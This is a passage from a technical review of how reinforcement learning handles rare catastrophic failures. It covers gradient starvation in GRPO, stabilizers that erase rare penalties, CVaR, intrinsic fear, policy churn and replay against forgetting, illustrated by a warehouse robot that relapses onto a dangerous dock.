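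Groups of attempts are often all wrong or all right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, this happens to a group of G attempts with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, as Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. For p = 0.1 and G = 8, that is 43%. They logged 800 groups of four while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Every answer was wrong in 54.75% of the groups and right in another 14.5%. Larger groups make this less common but don't eliminate it. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) used groups of 16 on harder problems and found that nearly 45% were all wrong early in training and about 35% at the end.

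*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems whose sampled answers are all wrong and a model's relative performance. This is weak evidence of harm, because a worse model will fail more problems anyway. To test the cause directly, Nie and colleagues replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. The update then pushes down the probability of every answer in an all-wrong group. They prove that, on average, this raises the chance that at least one answer in a future group is right.

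| Accuracy on GSM8K after 200 steps | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage relative to group mean | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed +1 / −1 | 73.8% | 85.8% |

The untrained model scored 25.5%, so the standard method learned almost nothing with groups of four. Most of the gap closes with groups of eight, which supports the diagnosis but makes the remedy's benefit look smaller. The starting score is also oddly low, since *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) started from 76% on the same problems with an older and smaller model. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to deliver answers it could already find. Consistent with this, Nie and colleagues found that training improved the success rate for a single attempt far more than the rate for 100 attempts.

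Feng and colleagues instead give a larger penalty to wrong answers in which the model was more confident, measured by average probability per token. The advantages in an all-wrong group are therefore no longer identical. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.6% for a Llama model and from 67.1% to 68.6% for a Qwen model, averaged over two runs each. The gains are small but also appear when the model has up to 16 attempts. But the method still subtracts the group mean, so the less confident wrong answers get a positive advantage and become more likely. This encourages the model to try different answers without any evidence that they are better.

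Graded rewards can have a similar effect in ordinary GRPO. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that a failed attempt gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group average. If the robot fell off the dock on all eight trips, GRPO would reinforce the trip where the fall was penalized least.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from its failures alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight attempts per problem. One version trained only on the correct answers and another only on the wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

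| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with correct answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 |

When Zhu and colleagues trained a model only by penalizing its wrong answers, it did almost as well on one attempt as with PPO or GRPO, and it kept its full range of solutions over 256 attempts. Training only on correct answers narrowed that range. Penalizing wrong answers can therefore be very useful on its own when a model already has good alternatives. The researchers list as a limitation that they mostly used Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics before this training starts.

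They also observe that the updates stop once the model no longer makes a mistake, and describe this as "effectively locking in successful experiences". The updates do stop, but "locking in" is too strong. On-policy training produces no more examples of a mistake the policy avoids, so nothing maintains the avoidance while updates for other problems keep changing the same weights. In their experiments, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but they did not establish whether old mistakes had come back.

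### How much information a reward carries

The company Thinking Machines argues in *LoRA Without Regret* that a policy-gradient method can learn about one bit per episode from a right-or-wrong reward, however long the episode is. A training run on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each would provide at most about 320,000 bits. By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided about 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte.

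Experiments with very small updates fit this estimate. Thinking Machines matched the results of full training while adjusting only a small add-on to the network. Morris and colleagues adjusted just 13 numbers (26 bytes), which raised their model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised training on worked solutions with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. This suggests that the model already had most of the skill and that bringing it out took little information.

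A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit on average, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the robot falls once in 10,000 trips, learning whether a trip ended in a fall provides about 0.0015 bits on average, but a fall provides log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13 bits. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) collects similar objections. Rishabh Agarwal argues that confirming a very rare solution should change the weights more than confirming a common one. Susan Zhang argues that the limit comes from a single binary reward at the end, and that rewards for intermediate steps would provide more information.

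These counts cover only the reward, not the trajectory. Morris and colleagues argue that, without the reward, the trajectory contains no useful signal for improving at the task, which is plausible for common outcomes. But the trajectory contains the cause of the fall (the speed, the load, the wet patch by the edge), and the algorithm uses it once, multiplied by a single number, before deleting it.

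### The case for discarding

The main argument for using only fresh data is that it keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. If the current policy collected the batch, the REINFORCE estimate, averaged over all possible batches, equals the true direction of improvement. PPO accepts a little bias by reusing each batch for several updates, and it clips the ratio to limit the harm. Old episodes would add either bias, if the algorithm ignores the change of policy, or extreme variance, if it corrects for the change with full importance weights. Ma and colleagues' experiments on Sokoban showed that replay carries a real risk in practice. When Nie and colleagues added a replay term to their fixed-reference method, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 67.8%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

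Morris and colleagues add that when a model attempts a problem afresh many times, the features that affect the reward consistently correlate with it, while irrelevant ones vary and cancel out. With enough new attempts, an algorithm therefore doesn't need to store the old ones. This works well for a math problem that the model can try eight times an hour, but badly for a fall that happens once in 10,000 trips. Without repeated falls, the irrelevant details of that trip, such as the color of the parcel, don't cancel out.

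Both arguments concern which data should enter the gradient, and neither requires deleting the episode. The program could keep the fall in a separate store, leave it out of every update, and let the robot look it up at the corner of the dock. The gradient computed from the robot's new trips would still be unbiased for the policy that made them, including its lookups.

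## How rare catastrophes count in the gradient

A separate store for the fall would matter less if training gave the fall enough weight. The plain gradient can do this, because it weights a disaster by its penalty as well as its frequency, so a large enough penalty makes up for rarity. This contradicts a common explanation for relapses like version 60's, which is that thousands of safe trips inevitably outweigh a single fall. But the weighting holds only on average over a great many trips, and several standard techniques for keeping training stable undo it.

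### One fall in 10,000 trips

Suppose a trip by the short cut without a fall earns 1 point more than a trip by the long aisle, and a fall, which happens once in 10,000 trips, subtracts 20,000 points. Falls then subtract an average of 20,000 / 10,000 = 2 points per trip. The short cut therefore earns 1 point less per trip on average than the long aisle, so the robot should take the long aisle.

Now suppose the robot learns from batches of 256 trips over the dock. The chance that a batch contains no fall is (1 − 1/10,000)²⁵⁶ ≈ 97.5%, and all of these batches favour the short cut by 1 point per trip. A batch with one fall averages (255 − 20,000) / 256 ≈ −77. So about 39 updates push the robot gently towards the dock for each one that pushes it hard away. The total over those 40 updates is 39 − 77 = −38, close to the true average of −1 per update. (Occasional batches with two falls make up the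 difference.)

The gradient is therefore correct on average, but it has high variance. The returns of single trips have a standard deviation of about 200, while the true difference in average return is 1. It takes (2 × 200)² = 160,000 trips over the dock, with about 16 falls, before that difference is twice its standard error. A robot that makes only 10,000 such trips has a 37% chance of never falling, and if it never falls, all of its data support the short cut.

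### How stabilizers turn variance into bias

Very large updates can leave a neural network with weights that produce large errors, so training programs usually limit them. The calculations below show how some common limits change the fall's effect on the update.

Gradient clipping shortens any batch gradient longer than a set maximum, without changing its direction. If the maximum is the size of an ordinary batch's gradient, the batch with the fall counts as −1 instead of −77, and there are still 39 updates in favour of the short cut for each one against it. The average update is now +0.95, so training teaches the robot to take the dock. Any maximum below about 39 times the ordinary size has this effect. Longer training doesn't help, because a bias, unlike variance, doesn't shrink as data accumulate. The average turns negative again if batches are larger than about 7,000 trips, because more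 than half of them then contain a fall.

Reward clipping is harsher, since DQN limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but clipping reduces this to 1, the same as for a pellet. The agent therefore learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. With clipping, a fall in the warehouse would cancel out only one successful short cut.

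| Update | Batch without a fall | Batch with one fall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | +1 | −77 | −1 |
| Gradient clipped to ordinary size | +1 | −1 | +0.95 |
| Rewards clipped to ±1 | +1 | +0.99 | +1.00 |

With clipped rewards, even a batch that contains a fall favours the short cut. DQN also clips the error, the gap between the target and the current estimate, and this alone would mislead the robot. Its estimate for the short cut would settle at about +0.9999, where the small errors on 9,999 safe trips balance the clipped error on one fall.

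Many policy-gradient programs divide advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as GRPO does within a group. In a batch with 128 trips on each route and no fall, if returns vary by about 10 points for other reasons, such as traffic, the short cut's lead of 1 point becomes 1/10 = +0.10. A fall puts the short cut 155 points behind on average, but it also raises the standard deviation to about 1,250, so the deficit becomes −155 / 1,250 = −0.12. The fall batch now counts for hardly more than a safe one, and there are about 78 safe batches for each fall batch. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would rise with it. In a batch of n trips, no trip can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean.

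Some stabilizers do less harm. The optimizer Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that this seems to neutralize many differences in reward scale. With the usual settings, the measure covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. If a fall occurs every 40 updates, the measure always includes some falls, so the divisor hardly changes from batch to batch and the average update keeps its sign. But if a fall occurred only once in 100,000 updates, it would move the weights about as far as 30 ordinary updates, no matter how large the penalty.

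### Avoiding the dock removes the evidence against it

So far the robot has kept using the dock. If it takes the dock on 80% of its trips, it falls on average once in 12,500 trips. At 2% it falls once in 500,000, and at 0.1% once in 10 million. The better the robot avoids the dock, the fewer falls its new data contain, and those falls are the evidence for avoiding it.

The gains from the short cut become rarer in the same proportion, so the average gradient still points the right way. But at 2% the robot goes through nearly 2,000 batches between falls, and almost all the dock trips in those batches make the dock look slightly better. The robot has to fall again to relearn to avoid the dock. If it avoids the dock almost completely, its data contain neither the gains nor the falls, and only updates for other places affect its chance of going back.

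Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) saw a version of this effect in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent crosses a maze in which the shortest path leads past a guard, who may demand a large payment. A separate program learned to make expensive guards more common in training, so that the agent would experience more bad outcomes. Once the agent avoided the short path, the guard's price no longer affected its returns, and the program gradually went back to ordinary guards. This did no harm in their experiment because the agent had essentially finished learning by then. In longer training on other tasks, the same change would remove bad outcomes from the data just when the agent needed to see them again.

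Prioritized replay helps only while the fall is still in the buffer. The other remedies either produce more falls, let the network handle large numbers, or change what the agent optimizes.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator can make wheels slip as often as an engineer likes. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, raise the probability of the event in simulation and then correct for this with importance weights. If the event has a true probability of ε and a simulated probability of ε̂, the weights are

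- ε / ε̂ for a transition in which the event happens
- (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) for one in which it doesn't

Suppose the simulated robot falls once in 100 trips over the dock. Each fall then has a weight of 0.01 and counts as −200, while a safe trip has a weight of about 1.01. The average is still −1, but 92% of batches now contain a fall. The standard deviation per trip drops from 200 to 20, so 1,600 trips give the precision that used to take 160,000.

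Frank and colleagues' algorithm also sets the probability of the rare event in simulation. It estimates how much the rare event and ordinary operation each contribute to a state's value, ignoring the signs, and samples the event in proportion to its share of the total. For the robot, these contributions are 2 and 1, so the robot would fall on two out of three simulated trips.

They tested the method on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years. Their algorithm increased the failure rate until each link failed about every 54 days. Its value estimates converged quickly, while those of a standard method varied widely and took much longer to reach the same answer. In a second test, on small random problems, the standard method was less accurate even with 2,300 times as many steps.

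These gains depend on knowing the true probability of the event. If an engineer believes that the robot falls only half as often as it really does, the weights halve the expected penalty for falling, and the short cut appears to break even. The method also assumes that the event doesn't depend on the agent's action, which is wrong if the robot slips more when it turns fast. And it only estimates the value of a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same weights in Q-learning, so the agent can also improve its policy. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) develops sampling methods for failures that build up over many steps, where earlier adaptive methods had scaled badly. These methods are meant to measure how often a system fails rather than to train it.

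*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2019; first published 2016) proposes training on disasters that never happened. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once. Before each real episode, a program searches for a situation in which the current agent would cause one. A judge, who may be a person, decides whether the invented record is catastrophic. If it is, the program adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and searches again. The disaster doesn't need a huge penalty, because the search continues until it finds no more failures. This would also counter the self-starving effect, since the search would detect that a robot had drifted back towards the dock before it fell.

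The search is the difficult part because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Christiano suggests training a second agent to find failures instead, but he sees serious problems with this and doesn't think it can work on its own. Rohin Shah adds in a comment that the judge can't judge the agent by outcomes alone, because if the environment can do anything, some disasters will happen whatever the agent does.

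### Rescaling large values

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art to replace reward clipping. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on (target − μ) / σ. Whenever μ or σ changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that all its predictions, converted back to the original units, stay the same.

Pop-Art also divides by a standard deviation, the step that made advantage normalization harmful, but it converts the network's outputs back to the original scale. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, under simple gradient descent, Pop-Art is equivalent to updating the last layer with the full error and dividing the updates to the other layers by σ². A fall therefore still changes the last layer in proportion to its penalty. Without the division, doubling the targets would quadruple the updates to the lower layers, even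 though only the scale had changed.

"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" describes a test in which a small network learned to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. Most were no larger than 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed small steps to remain stable when the large number appeared, so the network hardly improved on the examples in between. With Pop-Art, the network could take steps ten times as large and made much smaller errors.

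Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 Atari games, and the median score was almost unchanged. The agent learned to hunt ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man* but scored much lower on some other games. Still, designers have a reason to limit large values somehow. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), agents with neither clipping nor Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half the games.

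More recently, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function, on the simple game Catch. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. With rewards divided by 1,000, both versions scored close to zero.

Pop-Art can therefore keep the true penalty for a fall without destabilizing the network, but it doesn't give the robot any more falls to learn from. The robot would still need about 160,000 trips over the dock to learn reliably that the short cut loses a point.

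### Training on the worst trips

Another approach replaces the average return with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of returns:

CVaR_α = average of R over the trips where R ≤ q_α

Here R is a trip's return and q_α is the return that separates the worst fraction α of trips from the rest. For the short cut with α = 5%, the worst 500 of 10,000 trips contain one fall and 499 ordinary trips, so the CVaR is about −39. The long aisle scores 0. The two routes differ by 39 points in CVaR but only 1 point in average return, so CVaR makes the danger much more obvious.

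Optimizing CVaR also changes the goal. If a fall cost only 1,000 points, the shortcut would gain 0.9 points per trip on average, but its CVaR would be about −1, so the robot would avoid it. Some designers may want this caution, but they have to choose α, which determines how much average performance the robot gives up.

CVaR doesn't solve the sampling problem either. The standard training method collects a batch of trips and computes a policy gradient from the worst fraction α, weighting each trip by how far its return is below q_α. In a batch of 256 trips over the dock, it would use the worst 13. But 97.5% of batches contain no fall, so those 13 would usually just be slow trips.

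The method also wastes data. Greenberg and colleagues point out that it discards 95% of each batch if α is 5%, and 99% if α is 1%. Because the discarded episodes are the best ones, the agent may never learn from its successes. In their maze, the agent took the safe long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%. In the worst episodes, the agent usually reached neither the guard nor the goal, and the returns were all the same, so the gradient was zero.

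Their remedy starts by training on all the trips and gradually narrows to the worst ones, while making risky conditions more common. The agent learned the safe path only when they used both parts. In a driving game where the car ahead braked hard in 0.2% of its moves, the method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% and avoided the rare collisions that an ordinary agent had. But like Frank and colleagues' method, it needs some control over the training conditions.

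Newer methods remove that requirement. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every trip but reduces any return above a cap to the cap. The paper proves that if the cap equals q_α for the best CVaR policy, maximizing the average capped return gives that policy. Nobody knows this value in advance, so the program has to estimate it during training.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second term that learns the whole distribution of returns, so it can use all the trips. Luo and Delage tested the methods in a maze where the shortest path crosses a square with a highly variable reward. Ordinary CVaR training failed. Return capping earned high returns but didn't find the safe path in every run, while their method soon settled on it.

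The risky square in that maze gives a random reward on every visit, so the agent gets plenty of examples, which makes the problem much easier than learning from a fall that happens once in 10,000 trips. Luo and Delage's network also represents the distribution by a limited number of evenly spaced quantiles, and it would need more than 5,000 for even the lowest to reflect the fall. The newer methods make better use of the trips in a batch, but most of the robot's batches would still contain no fall.

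### Mistakes that end learning

In all these calculations, somebody repairs the robot after a fall and it goes on learning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that much of the field makes a similar assumption, called ergodicity, that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. If a fall destroys the only robot, there is no version 20, and any memory the robot had would contain only successful trips over the dock.

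Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a trap meets this standard easily, because no policy could do better from there. They show that, with probability 1, an asymptotically optimal agent either destroys itself or permanently loses the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could no longer do anything dangerous would have lost much of its capability.

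The proof considers an agent that has tried some course of action only a limited number of times. Some possible environment fits everything the agent has seen, but gives it the maximum reward forever if it tries once more. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try again. By the same reasoning, it has to keep trying everything, including whatever could destroy it. If each such attempt destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

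Better memory would not change this result, because the agents in the theorem already use their complete history to choose actions. They come to harm because they must keep testing every possibility for themselves. An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs, may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

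Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert, and asks for help less and less often. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The performance guarantee holds even if the mentor isn't an expert, but safety depends on the mentor already knowing to keep away from the edge of the dock.

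## Experiments in which agents return to forgotten mistakes

The agents in Cohen and colleagues' theorem come to harm because they keep exploring. Even without exploring, an agent can return to a danger it has learned to avoid, because training on safe situations has changed its estimate of the dangerous one. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) named this problem after Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who must push the same boulder uphill forever. They demonstrated it in a game with two actions and a state described by a single number.

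### How training elsewhere changes the value of the dock

Because a neural network shares its weights across states, an update for one state can change the estimate for another that the agent no longer visits. Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the robot estimate the value of a left turn as

Q(left) = a + b × d

where d is 1 if the turn leads onto the dock and 0 otherwise, and let going straight on always be worth 0. After the fall, training has brought the weights to a = 0 and b = −2. A turn onto the dock has an estimate of −2, so the robot goes straight on.

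Then somebody moves the packing station, and left turns elsewhere in the warehouse start to earn 3 points. Training on those turns raises a to 3. The estimate for the dock is now 3 − 2 = +1, so the robot turns onto it, although the dock has not changed and the robot has not been near it. b still reflects the fall, but it only measures how much worse the dock is than other left turns. Including the dock in the training batches would have lowered b to −5 and kept the estimate at −2.

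This is small-scale catastrophic forgetting, which shared weights make possible. A lookup table avoids it because the dock has its own cell, which stays at −2 until the robot makes that turn again. Lipton and colleagues point out that an agent with a table never forgets what it has learned about its environment, even as its policy changes. But a table doesn't let the robot generalize from one corner to another, as shared weights do, and it becomes impossibly large if the state is a camera image or a continuous position.

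A bigger replay buffer only postpones the problem, as Lipton and colleagues also argue, because states the policy no longer visits make up a shrinking share of the training data.

### Adventure Seeker and CartPole

In the game Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state s is the player's position, between 0 and 1, and each game starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. At every turn the player steps left or right, and the new position is

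s′ = s + 0.01a + noise

where a is −1 or +1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is typically about as large as the step itself. Each turn earns a reward of s, which makes it worthwhile to stand high on the hill. A player who goes past 1 or below 0 falls off, and the game ends.

The best policy is to move right when below a certain position and left when above it, leaving enough room for the noise. A player who does this can earn about 0.9 points per turn indefinitely. A player who starts in the middle and always moves right falls off after about 50 turns, with about 38 points.

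DQN quickly learned a good policy and stayed away from the edge. But as training continued, it collapsed into always moving right, and the player began to fall again. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. While the agent plays well, its data come from the safe part of the hill, where positions further right earn more. Without examples of falls, a network can easily predict that the reward keeps rising beyond the edge. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because it has no effect once the falls have left the buffer.

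The same thing happened in CartPole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent fails if the pole falls or the cart runs off the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but DQN settled at a constant rate of failures. The experiments used small networks, with one hidden layer of 128 units. They show that forgetting can happen in very easy tasks, but not how often it happens in large ones.

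An agent could also repeat a mistake because it sometimes acts at random. To separate this cause from forgetting, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, switched learning off in an on-policy agent playing Pong. When the agent chose its actions partly at random, switching learning off reduced its attempts at a heavily penalized move from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. When it always chose the most probable action, its attempts fell from 0.079 to 0.

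### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network to DQN. This fear model, F, estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. It works as follows:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the program puts the last k states in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The number k is called the fear radius.
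2. The program trains the fear model on batches that come half from each buffer, with a label of 1 for danger and 0 for safety.
3. DQN subtracts the fear from its usual target, which becomes r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′). The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty.

The danger buffer never deletes anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The fear model therefore keeps training on the fall, however long ago it happened, and keeps lowering the targets for states that lead to the dock. Unlike agents with some other memories of failure, this agent doesn't look up the fall when it acts.

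Drawing half of each batch from the danger buffer lets a single fall strongly influence the fear model. Suppose the robot has passed the same five positions on the dock so often that they make up 5% of the safe buffer, and that after its only fall, the danger buffer contains nothing but those five positions. A fear model that fits these batches perfectly will give those positions a score of 1 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 95%, although the robot falls on only one trip in 10,000. The score therefore greatly overstates the probability of a fall. It is a useful warning if the robot should stay off the dock, but a designer can't use it to decide whether the robot should.

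Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this caution can cost. They assume that

- every reward lies between 0 and 1
- the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε
- the fear model is accurate.

The best policy under the penalized rewards then earns, on average per step, at most λε less than the best policy under the original rewards. This is because the penalty would lower the original best policy's average reward by at most λε. The best policy for the penalized rewards does at least as well under the penalty, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. A second theorem covers a fear model that the program learns from data, and shows that the extra loss from the model's errors shrinks as the number of examples grows.

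The guarantee depends heavily on ε. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40. Since the average reward can't exceed 1, the bound is useful only if ε is below 1/40, meaning that the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in danger. In the warehouse, if the penalty for a fall were only 1,000 points, the short cut would be the better route on average, and the best policy would use the dock all the time. Intrinsic fear could then keep the robot away from a risk worth taking. The designer has to recognize a catastrophe afterwards and know that a good policy would rarely come close to one, but doesn't have to know where the danger is.

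In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In CartPole, the results depended more on the fear radius. With a radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing, because their fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole up. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20, and the agents did far better than plain DQN.

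The intrinsic fear experiments also included three Atari games, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced the number of lost lives. In *Seaquest*, it raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same, perhaps because the agent had found a way to trade lives for points. The largest improvement was in *Freeway*, where plain DQN never scored in the time allowed. That result shows that fear can speed up learning, but it is not evidence about forgetting, because plain DQN had not learned anything it could forget.

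Lipton and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of replaying the catastrophic states more often. This did no better than plain DQN, and they concluded that the agent needs a whole danger zone. One possible reason is that replaying the fall directly lowers the value of the last step, while a penalty on the states before it gives the robot an earlier warning. However, they report this test in one sentence without numbers, so it doesn't rule out oversampling in general.

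### Policy churn

The collapse in Adventure Seeker came after a period of good play. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a Q-learning agent's choices also change surprisingly often from one update to the next. In tests on 15 Atari games, a single update changed which action had the highest Q-value in about 9% of states for Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network.

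They also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the agent's chosen action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured number was about 1. At that rate, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its chosen action a million times in the average state. In Pong, the chosen action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped improving.

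To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues took partly trained agents and removed one possible source of change at a time. The churn continued with a fixed data distribution and with fixed targets. It dropped sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear function. They concluded that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state. By contrast, on some toy problems, exact methods with a table changed about one choice per state, or fewer, over all of training.

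Much of this churn is harmless because different moves often lead to the same score, and some of it is useful. Agents that made no deliberately random moves could still learn well, because churn made them try different actions. When Schaul and colleagues also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour, performance often collapsed.

An algorithm that widened the gap between the best action and the next best also reduced churn, which suggests that close decisions flip most easily. The robot's choice at the dock is close because the two routes differ by only 1 point on average, so churn could send the robot onto the dock for a few trips even if its long-run estimate were right. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends the analysis to agents with separate value and policy networks, where churn in each network adds to churn in the other.

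### Replay against forgetting

Replay can reduce forgetting if the buffer keeps old experience long enough. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2019), trained agents on three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments. Some agents learned all three tasks at once, while others learned them one at a time in a repeating cycle. Both groups had the same total experience. The table gives the average score over all of training.

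| Training | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| All tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| One task at a time | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| One at a time, with CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| One at a time, with CLEAR but no cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |

One network could learn all three tasks together, so the tasks did not conflict. The low scores in the third row come from forgetting each task while training on the others. CLEAR, the method Rolnick and colleagues propose, recovers most of the loss. Half of its training data are new and half come from a buffer, and capped importance weights correct for the age of the old data. CLEAR also stores the action probabilities of the policy that collected each experience and penalizes the current policy for departing from them. This penalty is the "cloning"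 in the last row.

Unlike PPO, CLEAR would give the robot's updates a term that refers to version 20 and its choice of the long aisle. But the buffer would also contain trips by version 10, and cloning those would pull the robot back towards the dock. Rolnick and colleagues expect the later, better policies to outweigh the earlier ones as they fill more of the buffer.

The method also worked with a buffer of 5 million transitions in a run of 900 million, though the agent forgot slightly more. The buffer held a uniform random sample of everything the agent had experienced, so each transition had a 1 in 180 chance of being in it at the end of the run. Such a sample is large enough for a task that supplies millions of similar transitions, but it would probably not include the robot's only fall.

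In a further test on six Atari games, agents without CLEAR forgot a great deal but quickly recovered their old scores when they played a forgotten game again. The robot, however, would have to fall again to relearn the danger of the dock this way.

Agents can forget skills even without a deliberate switch between tasks. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues studied agents that had learned some skills before reinforcement learning began. The agents got worse in the parts of a game that they did not reach early in the new training. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, standard methods for retaining knowledge raised the best score for a neural network from 5,000 points to over 10,000.

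### Do large models still forget?

Reinforcement learning looks better in recent studies of large pretrained models, at least compared with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while leaving unrelated skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing much of the old ability.

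Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model. For example, a network might have to show whether a handwritten digit is even by naming any even digit. For a picture of a 4, it starts with probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "8" and 0.2 for odd digits. Reinforcement learning tries the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, which tends to move the probabilities towards 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". Supervised training on the label "8" would push the probability of "8" towards 1. Both solutions always give a correct answer, but the first is closer to the original model, with a distance (KL divergence) of 0.22 compared with 1.61 for the second.

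The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment of this kind, and 71% in the language models. Supervised training on labels chosen to keep the network as close as possible to the original caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which supports the explanation. A comparison of four training methods also supports it. The two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

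Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models on other tasks. They found that the benefit came from the on-policy data rather than from a KL penalty or the way the algorithm estimates advantages. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, and severe forgetting when they learned by supervised fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning but learned the new task more slowly. KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting in that study.

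Staying close to the starting point does not always help the robot. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the loss of skills the model had before reinforcement learning, but the robot needs to keep a correction it learned during reinforcement learning. If version 10 is the starting point, staying close to it means staying close to the dock. Shenfeld and colleagues also caution that nobody knows whether the link between KL divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models, and they did not test off-policy reinforcement learning.

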